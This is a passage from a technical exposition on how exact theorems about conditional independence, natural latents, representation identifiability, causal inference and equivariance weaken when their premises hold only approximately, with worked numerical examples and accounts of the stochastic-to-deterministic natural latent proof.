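- B and C are independent given D.

Together, the premises imply that C and D are independent. Kenig and Suciu use a distribution over four bits from Tarik Kaced and Andrei Romashchenko to show that no factor works.

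| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

Three of the premises hold exactly. C is always 0 when A is 0, and D is always 0 when A is 1, so C and D are independent given A. They are also independent given B, because D is constant when B is 0 and C is constant when B is 1. A and B are independent because B is a fair bit whatever the value of A.

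The remaining premise fails slightly. Among the outcomes with D = 0, the events B = 1 and C = 1 each have probability about 2ε, and they never occur together. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability about 4ε². The dependence is also of order ε², with I(B; C | D) about 2.9ε² bits.

The conclusion fails by much more than the premises. D is close to a fair bit, but it is always 0 when C is 1. Observing C = 1 therefore gives about one bit of information about D. This happens with probability ε, so I(C; D) is close to ε bits. At ε = 0.01, the premises fail by 0.00029 bits in total and the conclusion by 0.0098 bits, a ratio of 34. The ratio is about 350 at ε = 0.001 and about 3,500 at ε = 0.0001. It grows without bound as ε falls, so no λ works for every distribution.

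This distribution is also an example of Huber contamination. In the uncontaminated distribution, A and C are always 0 and B and D are copies of the same fair bit, so all the premises and the conclusion hold exactly. Contaminating it at rate 2ε with the two lower rows of the table gives the distribution here. At ε = 0.01, the direct contamination bound limits the conclusion's defect to 0.16 bits, and the actual defect is far below that. The conclusion therefore remains nearly true, but someone who knew only the premises' defects would have no linear bound to show this.

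### A square root instead of a factor

The implication itself follows from an inequality that František Matúš proved in 2007. In the form Kenig and Suciu use, it holds for every distribution and every whole number k from 1 upwards:

I(C; D) ≤ I(C; D | A) + ((k + 3)/2) · I(C; D | B) + I(A; B) + ((k − 1)/2) · I(B; C | D) + (1/k) · I(B; D | C).

If the four premises hold exactly, only the last term remains. A large enough k makes that term as small as one likes, so I(C; D) must be zero. If the premises hold only approximately, a larger k still shrinks the last term but also magnifies the defects in the premises, so the best k balances the two effects. In the example with ε = 0.01, I(B; D | C) is 0.92 bits and the best choice is k = 80. The inequality then gives I(C; D) ≤ 0.023 bits, a little more than twice the true value.

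If B and D are single bits and the premises' defects add up to s, the best choice of k gives a bound of roughly √(2s) on the conclusion's error. This bound goes to zero as s does, but slowly, since halving it requires reducing s to a quarter of its value.

Covariance behaves the same way, and Kenig and Suciu use an algebraic version of it as a warm-up. A quantity with zero variance has zero covariance with everything. But a quantity with variance 0.0001 can have a covariance of 0.01 with a quantity of variance 1, and as the variance shrinks further, the ratio of covariance to variance grows without limit. In place of a linear bound, one has

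covariance ≤ (1/η) · variance of the first + (η/4) · variance of the second

for every η > 0.

Kenig and Suciu prove that this kind of rescue is nearly always available for conditional independence. For every η > 0 there is a factor λ such that

defect of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the defects of the premises) + η × H(all variables).

The exception is technical and involves limits of entropies. Each distribution of n variables has a list of entropies, one for every group of variables, and some lists are limits of such lists without belonging to any distribution. The theorem covers only implications that also hold for these limits. Kaced and Romashchenko found an implication that holds for every distribution but fails for one of these limits, so the theorem does not apply to it.

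Matúš's inequality is less useful when the variables are large. If B and D are strings of 1,000 bits, its last term can be as large as 1000/k bits. Keeping that term to at most 0.01 bits requires k = 100,000, which multiplies the defects of two of the premises by about 50,000.

### From a noisy latent to a function of the data

The replacement problem for natural latents requires a different kind of relaxation, because its conclusion is that something exists. A latent Λ is *stochastic* if the errors I(X; Y | Λ), I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y) are small, and *deterministic* if I(X; Y | Λ), H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are small. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. In April 2025 they offered 500 dollars for a proof.

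A comment under their later proof gives the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If the temperature explains any link between the two, and checking your skin after seeing the mirror gives you almost no more information about the temperature, then temperature is a stochastic natural latent. It isn't deterministic, since a foggy mirror leaves many temperatures possible. But whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror is close to a deterministic natural latent, provided that the mirror fogs and goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

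In the exact case, where all three stochastic errors are zero, the coarser variable always exists. It is the component label from the Gács–Körner diagram, which is a deterministic natural latent. The rest of Λ is noise that one can discard.

This argument fails for approximate latents because the diagram may then have only one component. The last section showed that the label of a clean distribution survives contamination with only small errors, so the conjecture matters when no such clean distribution is known. The conjecture also requires a single constant that works for observations with any number of values.

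*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* lists maximality and approximate uniqueness among the advantages of deterministic natural latents. A stochastic latent is never unique, since one can always append more coin flips to it.

### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof on 22 August 2025, under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The constant was about 9. The argument had three steps:

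1. Discard Λ and draw a replacement Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given X, ignoring Y. One redundancy error is now exactly zero, because Y has no influence on Λ′ beyond what X has. A lemma was supposed to guarantee that the other errors grow by at most a factor of 9.
2. Keeping that error at zero, improve Λ′ until neither of the remaining errors can fall without the other rising.
3. At such an optimum, a calculation shows that if two latent values can both occur with the same x, they imply the same distribution for Y. Merging them therefore costs nothing. Once all such values have been merged, each x has only one latent value, so the latent is a function of X.

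The lemma in the first step came from an earlier post by the same two researchers, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Its proof began by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seemed enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors. For two nearly equal distributions, KL divergence is approximately proportional to the squared *Hellinger distance*, the ordinary geometric distance between the square roots of the probabilities. Three steps, each of length at most √δ, cover a distance of at most 3√δ, and squaring this gives the factor of 9.

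Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were studying the proof to improve its constant when, after about 20 hours, they found that the lemma was false (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). The approximation by Hellinger distance requires the ratio of every pair of matching probabilities to be close to 1. Blanking shrinks both probabilities in a pair together, so 0.4 and 0.1 might become 0.0004 and 0.0001. This makes their difference tiny but leaves their ratio at 4.

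They also had a counterexample in which resampling made an error more than ten times larger. Nearly all the probability was on a single outcome, and some of the others were so improbable that ordinary computer arithmetic was unreliable. One of the pair spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before believing the result. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding error. Further work showed that the error could grow by an arbitrarily large factor, so no larger constant could make the lemma true. Wentworth and Lorell told readers they were more than 80 percent sure the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

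### How resampling goes wrong

A machine with three possible states illustrates the problem. It is on with a small probability r, and X records whether it is on. Y records whether it makes a noise, which it does half the time when on and never when off. If the latent Λ is Y, then Λ mediates exactly between X and Y, and X adds no information about Λ once Y is known. The only error is I(Λ; Y | X), which is one bit when the machine is on and zero when it is off, so it averages r bits.

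Resampling Λ from X gives Λ′, which is 0 when the machine is off and a fresh coin toss when it is on. With probability r/4, the machine is on but silent and Λ′ is 1. Someone who hears no noise is almost certain that the machine is off, but Λ′ = 1 proves that it is on. The surprise is about log₂(2/r) bits, which grows without limit as r shrinks. Silence and Λ = 1 never occurred together before resampling, so that combination added nothing to the original errors.

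| Probability that the machine is on | Growth of the error, KL | Growth of the error, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.8 times | 0.87 times |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 times | 0.90 times |
| 10⁻⁹¹ | 76 times | 0.90 times |

The lemma assumed that every combination of values has positive probability. Giving each missing combination a probability far smaller than r satisfies that assumption and hardly changes the ratios. The example rules out proving the conjecture through resampling, but the conjecture still holds here because Y is already a deterministic latent with a total error of r.

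The error depends on which distribution is used for averaging. The divergence between the original distribution and the resampled rule for predicting Λ from Y is about 0.86r when averaged over the original distribution, which is smaller than the error at the start. Soon after the flaw came to light, Wentworth and Lorell proved that this version of the error never exceeds the sum of the two original redundancy errors. This was less than they needed, because after resampling, the error must be averaged over the new distribution.

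### KL or Jensen–Shannon

The last column of the table uses a different measure, to which Lorell turned in October 2025. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two distributions U and V with their average W = (U + V)/2:

JS(U, V) = ½ KL(U‖W) + ½ KL(V‖W).

No probability under U can be more than twice the corresponding probability under W, so the log of their ratio is at most one bit. The square root of the divergence is also a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. KL divergence has neither property, and the failed lemma needed something like both.

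Using Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the errors, Lorell proved that resampling the latent from X can increase them only by a limited amount. Suppose the latent's redundancy errors are δ₁ and δ₂ and its mediation error is δ₃. Resampling reduces the first error to zero, and the other two become at most (2√δ₁ + √δ₂)² and (2√δ₁ + √δ₃)². If all three errors start at 0.01 bits, the two that remain are at most 0.09 bits each. This repaired the lemma but not the whole theorem, because the later steps of the August proof relied on the algebra of KL divergence.

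Contamination is a reason to measure mediation error with Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than conditional mutual information. Measured in bits, Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than total variation distance. If X and Y are independent given Λ under P, contamination at rate ε moves the distribution by at most ε in total variation and its conditionally independent version by at most 3ε, so the Jensen–Shannon mediation error is at most 4ε. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.04 bits, even for variables with infinitely many values, for which conditional mutual information has no bound.

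The same insensitivity is a drawback when the amount of information matters. When the earlier eavesdropper receives the whole 1,000-bit key 1 percent of the time, mutual information is 9.9 bits, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence from independence is only about 0.005 bits, and it would be practically the same for a million-bit key. KL divergence also has a direct meaning, as the average number of extra bits needed to encode data using a wrong model. It obeys the chain rule, on which the sum rule for natural latents and all the factors earlier in this section depend, whereas Jensen–Shannon divergence has no equally simple rule for adding up errors. Jensen–Shannon divergence seems better for showing that two distributions are hard to tell apart, but poor for limiting how much one variable reveals about another. Lorell left open which to use for latents.

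### Evidence for the conjecture

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original KL version. They began with two deterministic latents that are always available. A constant latent has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X; Y). A copy of X has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is H(X|Y), and likewise for a copy of Y. So some deterministic latent always has a total error of at most

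min { I(X; Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) }.

The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least a fixed fraction of this minimum, but a reader pointed out that this bound does not hold in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits agree and whose other bits are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet all three quantities in the minimum equal k bits.

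The approach does better for single bits. Suppose that two fair bits differ 11 percent of the time. A constant latent and a copy of either bit each have a total error of 0.5 bits, and no other function of the pair does better. A noisy latent can have a smaller error. Suppose it is a coin toss when the bits differ and equals their common value with 95 percent probability when they agree. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is 0.10 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The total error of the best deterministic latent is 1.82 times as large.

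This was also the worst ratio that Gillen and Harwood could find. They came close to proving that it is the maximum for pairs of fair bits. Long automated searches over three-valued variables gave ratios of about 1.79, but the optimiser often got stuck, so those searches were weaker evidence. In January 2026 they still thought the conjecture was true but had no good lead on a proof. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might find a proof within a year or two.

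### The proof of August 2026

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to write it. The theorem is that there is a constant K such that, for all X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of the data satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ K × ( I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; Y | X) + I(Λ; X | Y) )

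for every latent Λ. The constant in the proof was 1,771.

Lean rules out invalid steps, but the statement it checks might still differ from the one people wanted. That is a real risk when a language model also writes the definitions. Here, an independent version of the conjecture reduced that risk. Another researcher had written it in Lean without using AI before the proof appeared, and a little extra code made the proof work for that version too.

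Others soon lowered the constant K, first to 698 and then to 96, and proved the result for more than two observations, with constants that depend on the number of observations. A new example showed that K must be at least 1.948, so the factor of 1.82 was not the worst case. The true value of K is between 1.948 and 96.

Whether the theorem is useful in practice depends on the size of the constant K. In the example of two runs of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, the bias is a stochastic latent with errors of about 1 bit in total, so the theorem with K = 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most about 96 bits. But the runs share only 3.9 bits, so a constant latent already has errors of at most 3.9 bits. With K = 2 the bound would be about 2 bits, which is better than the constant latent. With K = 96 and observations that share 10 bits, the theorem improves on the constant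 latent only if the stochastic errors total less than about a tenth of a bit. None of the examples with continuous noise in the last section meet this condition.

The proof does not explain much yet. Lorell declined to write it out in prose because he considered it unfit for human readers, and he expects a proof with a nearly tight constant to be more informative. The theorem shows that the weaker definition of a natural latent leads to the stronger one, but nobody has determined exactly how much the approximation worsens.

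### Why the theorem bounds a sum

A stochastic latent cannot always be replaced by a deterministic one that mediates at least as well and has redundancy errors larger by at most a constant factor. Two noisy bits give a counterexample, so a theorem cannot treat the errors separately in this way.

Let X and Y be fair bits that differ 10 percent of the time. Their mutual information is then 0.531 bits, and H(X|Y) is 0.469 bits. Suppose the latent equals X with probability t and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is (1 − t) × 0.531 bits, and its two redundancy errors are t × 0.469 bits and zero.

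A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one cannot be constant, because a constant latent has the full mediation error of 0.531 bits. Every other function of the two bits has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, which is at least 1/t times that of the stochastic latent. At t = 0.01, the error rises from 0.0047 bits to at least 0.469 bits, and the ratio grows without bound as t approaches 0.

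At t = 0.01 the total error is nearly the same for both latents: 0.530 bits for the stochastic one and 0.531 for the constant one. They differ because the stochastic latent reveals X at random, and changing the probability of revealing it can place the latent anywhere on the straight line between "constant" and "copy of X". A deterministic latent can only be at one of the two ends. The total error at any point on the line lies between the totals at the ends, so one end always has a total at least as low. But moving to that end can increase one of the separate errors by an arbitrarily large factor.

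Loosening the requirement slightly removes this counterexample. If the deterministic latent's mediation error may be up to 0.01 bits larger, the constant latent qualifies whenever t is below about 0.019, and the ratio in this family stays below about 53. It is still unknown whether some loosened version holds for all distributions.

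## Models that predict almost alike but differ inside

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem for natural latents also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models never do.

Many *identifiability* theorems state that if two models in some class make identical predictions, their internals must also match, up to a harmless change such as a rotation. If the predictions are only nearly identical, the internals can be nearly the same or completely different, depending on what "nearly identical" means.

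### A channel that copies or outputs noise

Suppose a channel takes in a random string X of a million bits and outputs a string Y that is either a perfect copy of X or pure noise. Alice is almost certain that Y is a copy, and gives noise a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Bob is almost certain that Y is noise, and gives copying a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

Alice uses X itself as her latent. Its only error, H(X|Y), is a million bits if the channel outputs noise, so the average error is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁹ bits. Bob uses a constant, whose only error, I(X; Y), is also about 10⁻⁹ bits under his distribution. Each latent is therefore almost perfectly natural under its owner's distribution, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

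The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice expects matching strings and gives them 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob does. The ratio is reversed for strings that don't match.

One objection is that Alice's and Bob's distributions are far apart. Alice gives the event X = Y a probability of nearly 1 and Bob gives it nearly 0, so the total variation distance between their distributions is close to its maximum. It is unclear why two agents who disagree that much should share any concepts.

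Alice needs about a million bits to encode a typical pair of strings, and a code designed for Bob's distribution would add only 50. That difference is small by the theory's own standard, since the theory measures all its other errors in bits. The example therefore rules out a relaxation in which the latents differ by at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the errors and the KL divergence. The multiple would have to be 20,000 here, and it grows without limit as the strings get longer.

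The problem comes from Bob's mediation error. His constant latent doesn't explain why the two strings would match, but the error is tiny under his distribution because a match is very unlikely there. Under Alice's distribution the strings nearly always match, and the same latent has a mediation error of about a million bits.

If Bob's latent M mediated exactly under his own distribution, this could not happen. Conditional mutual information is the smallest KL divergence from a distribution to any other in which X and Y are independent given M. Bob's distribution would be one of those, so the mediation error of M under Alice's distribution would be at most the KL divergence from hers to his. For Alice's latent Λ, the translation theorem then gives

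H(Λ|M) ≤ H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y) + KL(Alice‖Bob),

which is about 50 bits in this example.

When Bob's mediation is only approximate, total variation distance still bounds the change in the mediation error. For million-bit strings and a distance of 0.01, Shirokov's inequality limits that change to about 10,000 bits.

That much can really go wrong, even between distributions that meet the objection. Let Alice now be certain that the channel outputs noise, while Bob thinks that it copies 1 percent of the time. Bob's distribution is then Alice's with contamination at rate 0.01. Their total variation distance is 0.01, and the KL divergence from Alice's to Bob's is 0.0145 bits. A constant is an exact natural latent for Alice. Bob can use a latent that equals X when the strings match and is blank otherwise. Its redundancy errors are only 0.08 bits each, because someone who sees one string is unsure only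 whether the other matches it. But it carries about 10,000 bits that Alice's constant lacks. (The KL divergence in the other direction is also about 10,000 bits.)

### Latents that both agents can use

One repair is to have both agents build their latents by the same method. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proposes redrawing every observation from its distribution given all the others, and using the redrawn values as the latent. Suppose there are three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die. To redraw the first batch, one picks a plausible bias given the other two and simulates 500 new rolls with it. The second and third batches are redrawn the same way. The new rolls keep what the batches have in common and replace everything else with fresh noise. In a test on normal variables, a latent known in advance had a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 2.139 bits. The resampled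 latent did about as well, with errors of 0.001 and 2.131 bits.

If Alice and Bob both follow this recipe, the chain rule limits how far apart their latents can be. The average divergence between their rules for redrawing any one observation is at most KL(Alice‖Bob). With n observations, each redrawn independently, the average divergence between the two latents given the data is therefore at most

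n × KL(Alice‖Bob).

For the first pair of agents, this bound is 100 bits, which is also the true value. That is far less than a million, but the bound limits only how the latents are distributed. Alice's redrawn strings are copies of what she saw and Bob's are almost always noise, so nobody could work out hers from his. The repair is more useful when the divergence is well below one bit. For the second pair, the bound is 0.029 bits, and someone who saw the data and one of the latents could rarely tell which agent it came from.

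Another repair is to require that a latent stay natural when the mixture weights change. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers data that mix several distributions, with weights αⱼ, and a latent computed from the data by a fixed rule. If the latent's errors are at most ε for all possible weights, they are at most ε for each component, since all the weight can be put on that component. The post calls this version trivial and also states a theorem that assumes less. The errors need to be small at only one set of weights, provided that they don't change to first order when the weights do. The error under component j is then at most the mixture's error divided by αⱼ.

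This is correct for redundancy, and the condition on changes isn't needed, because a mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of its components' errors. The channel shows how weak the bound can be. Alice's latent has a redundancy error of about 10⁻⁹ bits. Dividing that by the 2⁻⁵⁰ weight on noise gives a million bits, which is exactly the latent's error when the channel outputs noise.

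The theorem is false for mediation. A counterexample is a mixture of two components, one in which two fair bits always agree and one in which they always differ. At equal weights the bits are independent, so a constant latent has a mediation error of zero. Zero is the minimum possible error, so a small change in the weights doesn't change the error to first order. Yet within each component the error is a full bit. The proof wrongly treats an average over a single component as an average over each component. Requiring the error to stay small over a range of weights isn't enough either, because in this example it stays below 0.0073 bits for all weights between 45 and 55 percent.

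The trivial version is therefore the one to rely on, and it is useful for the channel. Alice's latent fails when all the weight is on noise, and Bob's constant fails when all the weight is on copying. The latent that equals X when the strings match and is blank otherwise passes. Its mediation error is practically zero at any weights, and its redundancy errors never exceed one bit each. Under either agent's original distribution, the redundancy errors are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, far smaller than the errors of the latents Alice and Bob had chosen. They could therefore have shared a concept from the start, although their own distributions didn't require them to use it.

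### Equal predictions and equal embeddings

Similar questions arise for neural networks, where the internals are vectors of numbers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, called its *embedding*. The model also has a vector g(y), an *unembedding*, for each possible label or next word y. It predicts y with probability

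p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, and so do many image classifiers.

For this class, equal predictions imply that the embeddings are equal up to an invertible linear map. To see why, compare the probabilities of two labels:

log( p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left-hand side depends only on the predictions, so if two models predict alike, their right-hand sides are equal. M labels with linearly independent difference vectors give M linear equations, and solving them expresses one model's embedding as a fixed matrix times the other's. The theorem requires more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement because it has about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) and its embeddings have at most a few thousand dimensions.

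The argument relies on ratios of probabilities, and KL divergence hardly constrains these ratios for unlikely labels. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of almost 1 for a photograph. One gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁵ and "spaceship" 10⁻¹⁰, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.00017 bits. But the natural logarithm of the ratio between "dog" and "spaceship" is 11.5 in one model and −11.5 in the other, and the embeddings have to reflect that difference.

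Nielsen and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there are two models with a KL divergence below ε whose embeddings are not related by any linear map. They start from one model and shuffle its unembeddings among the labels, moving each cluster of inputs along with its label. Then they lengthen all the unembeddings. Both models become more confident in the label on which they agree, so their disagreement about the other labels contributes less and less to the KL divergence. The embeddings do not change.

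| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean canonical correlation is 1 if a linear map relates the two sets of embeddings and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

Training reduces KL divergence, so this distance matters here even though one might object, as with the channel, that it is the wrong one. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note that if the data come from a model in the class, another model's KL divergence from it equals that other model's expected loss minus the minimum expected loss. Two models can therefore both have expected losses arbitrarily close to the minimum and still have unrelated embeddings.

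Models that predict almost alike can also differ in their abilities. One such ability is *in-context learning*, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Position* (2024) shows that for a language model with this ability, there is another that lacks it within any given KL divergence, however small. The two models differ on prompts that the training distribution almost never produces.

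### Distances that do control embeddings

The 2025 paper also constructs a distance between models that guarantees similar embeddings when it is small enough. For each label, it takes the log-probability under each model, rescales it by how much the label's log-ratio varies, and computes the standard deviation across inputs of the difference between the models. It then does the same with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. The distance is essentially the largest of these numbers. If it is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the embeddings, after a linear change of coordinates that the unembeddings determine, is at most 2Mε, where M is the embedding dimension. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

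Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in ResNet18 image networks with two-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one training run the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The distance between them was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply.

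This shows that equally good models can differ inside. It is weaker evidence that models with nearly equal predictions differ inside, because the KL divergence between these two models' predictions was about 1.1, almost as large as the test loss. Ten classes also have very little room in two dimensions, which may make such rearrangements more likely.

In a second experiment, by contrast, wider networks had more similar embeddings. The networks classified points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, and had three layers with a width of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. The researchers trained 20 networks of each width and kept those with more than 90 percent accuracy. With six classes, they kept 16 of the narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest. As width increased, the distance between networks also fell on average and varied less. Larger networks may therefore tend towards a common solution even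 though the training loss doesn't force them to. However, the tasks were tiny, and the theory doesn't predict how far the trend continues.

The 2026 paper uses a simpler distance. A model's *logits* are the numbers f(x) · g(y), shifted so that they average zero over the labels, and the *logit distance* is the root mean square difference between two models' logits. It bounds the dissimilarity of the embeddings too. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some τ > 0, and then

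(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on τ is the best possible apart from logarithmic terms, and that Jensen–Shannon divergence does no better. It helped with resampled latents, where unbounded ratios caused the trouble, but here the ratios contain the information we want to preserve.

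### Inner layers and the variables behind the data

These results concern only the last layer, and researchers often look for concepts in earlier ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove a bound for inner layers. Suppose that the part of the network after the layer changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. If two trained networks have exactly the same outputs, their inner representations agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

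c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the network. For small L, halving the error requires cutting L to a quarter. The theorem allows for distortion inside the network but still requires equal outputs, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test.

Other theorems concern recovering the true variables behind the data, and these can fail when their assumptions about the world are slightly wrong. In *nonlinear independent component analysis*, hidden independent variables pass through an unknown function, and the goal is to reconstruct them from the output. Some theorems guarantee this up to a linear map if the function is polynomial or piecewise linear. But such functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including functions for which reconstruction is impossible. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear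 Representation Learning*, conclude that an arbitrarily small violation of the assumption can make these guarantees worthless. Hypotheses that are dense among their alternatives have the same problem, as we saw earlier.

Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with a piecewise linear function that twists the plane, rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Applied to normally distributed points, the twist leaves the distribution almost unchanged. In theory it is identifiable up to a linear map. But when they started a neural network at the correct solution and trained it on the data, it moved away and ended up at a plain rotation or reflection.

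If the unknown function nearly preserves small distances, the hidden variables can still be recovered up to a linear map and a small error. If the variables are also independent and not normally distributed, the only remaining ambiguity besides the small error is their order and sign. Few functions come close to preserving distances, so an adversary can't use them to approximate every function.

### Causal effects that lose precision

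Causal inference has identifiability theorems as well. Suppose we know which variables affect which and where hidden common causes act, but we can only observe the system, not experiment on it. For some causal graphs, the observed distribution still determines what an experiment would show, and a known algorithm computes the answer. Schulman and Srivastava, in *Stability of Causal Inference*, asked how accurate the observed probabilities have to be. They found graphs with n observed variables on which any algorithm loses roughly √n bits of precision.

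In these graphs, the calculation alternates between multiplying many conditional probabilities and averaging over a variable. Multiplying n factors that are each too large by a fraction ε makes the product too large by a fraction of about nε. Averaging reduces this error, but Schulman and Srivastava choose the probabilities so that at least an eleventh of it (on a logarithmic scale) remains for the next round of multiplication. For example, in a graph with 6,005 yes-or-no variables and five such rounds, their lower bound implies that a small relative error in the input can grow by a factor of at least 280 million, which is a loss of 28 bits.

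The input errors in this result change the probability of every outcome by at most a factor close to 1. This bound keeps the total variation distance and the KL divergence in both directions small, and it controls the log-ratios that mattered for embeddings. The computed causal effects can still have large errors, because the function that turns observed probabilities into causal effects is unstable. Leaving a weak arrow out of the graph can do the same damage as an error in the data.

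Some graphs behave differently. If no chain of hidden common causes connects the manipulated variable to a variable it directly affects, the error grows by a factor of at most 4n + 1, where n is the number of variables. For 6,005 variables, that is about 24,000, or 15 bits. An analyst can check the graph for such chains before collecting any data.

### Carrying a concept from one model to another

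Researchers often look for a concept in a model with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the embedding. If two models predict exactly alike, the identifiability theorem implies that an invertible linear map turns a probe for one into a probe for the other, so a concept found in one is also represented in the other. For models that are only close, Nielsen and colleagues prove that the best probe on the second model has an error, measured as KL divergence, of at most a constant times the squared logit distance. The constant depends on how the concept's probe relates to the first model's unembeddings, so the guarantee is weak for a concept that hardly affects the outputs.

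The test used *distillation*, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The images showed birds of 33 classes, and each bird also had one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher had learned both the classes and the attribute values. The results are averages over 25 students of each kind.

| Model | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
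|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would get the attribute right about 3 percent of the time. The KL-trained students classified birds slightly better than their teacher but had lost almost all the attribute information that a linear probe could recover.

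The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't compare students at equal KL divergence. It does show that ordinary distillation can discard a concept without a noticeable effect on accuracy. A drawback of matching logits is that the student also copies the teacher's probabilities for very unlikely labels, and these probabilities may be mostly noise. Nobody in this line of work has yet run the experiment on large language models.

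Similar accuracy or a small KL divergence is poor evidence that a concept carries over from one model to another. Small differences between all the logits are better evidence, at least for the last layer. Fitting a new probe on the second model and testing it on labelled examples is better still, and requires no theorem about how alike the two models are. The test should include enough rare cases, because a model can lack a concept that matters only in those cases with little effect on any average metric.

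Many separately trained networks have similar embeddings. This is consistent with the theorems here, which imply that the similarity must come from something other than low loss, such as the architecture or the training process. Changing either could therefore remove the similarity, even if the loss stayed the same.

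## Exact and approximate invariance

People call three properties invariance, and contamination affects them very differently. An architecture can guarantee invariance, as when a model that adds up its inputs ignores their order. A model can also learn to treat transformed inputs alike without such a guarantee. Statisticians call a prediction rule invariant when it works the same way across hospitals or countries.

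### Symmetry built into an architecture

Invariance is a special case of *equivariance*, which means that transforming the input has a known effect on the output:

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)) for every input x and every transformation t.

Here t′ is the matching transformation of the output. If a photograph moves ten pixels to the right, a map of its edges should move by the same amount. If t′ leaves the output unchanged, f is invariant. When the equation follows from the way f is built, it holds for every input, including contaminated ones.

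On a computer, the equation is only nearly true, because rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the computer can only represent every eighth whole number at that size. Such errors are usually tiny. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports errors of 3 × 10⁻⁷ or less for a network with built-in rotational symmetry.

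A more serious problem is *aliasing*, in which a pattern too fine for a grid shows up as a different, coarser pattern. Convolutional networks apply the same filter at every position in an image, so moving the image by one pixel moves the filter's output by one pixel. But many of these networks then keep only every second pixel of the output. If the output is stripes with alternating values of 1 and 0, this can leave only ones, and moving the stripes by one pixel would then leave only zeros.

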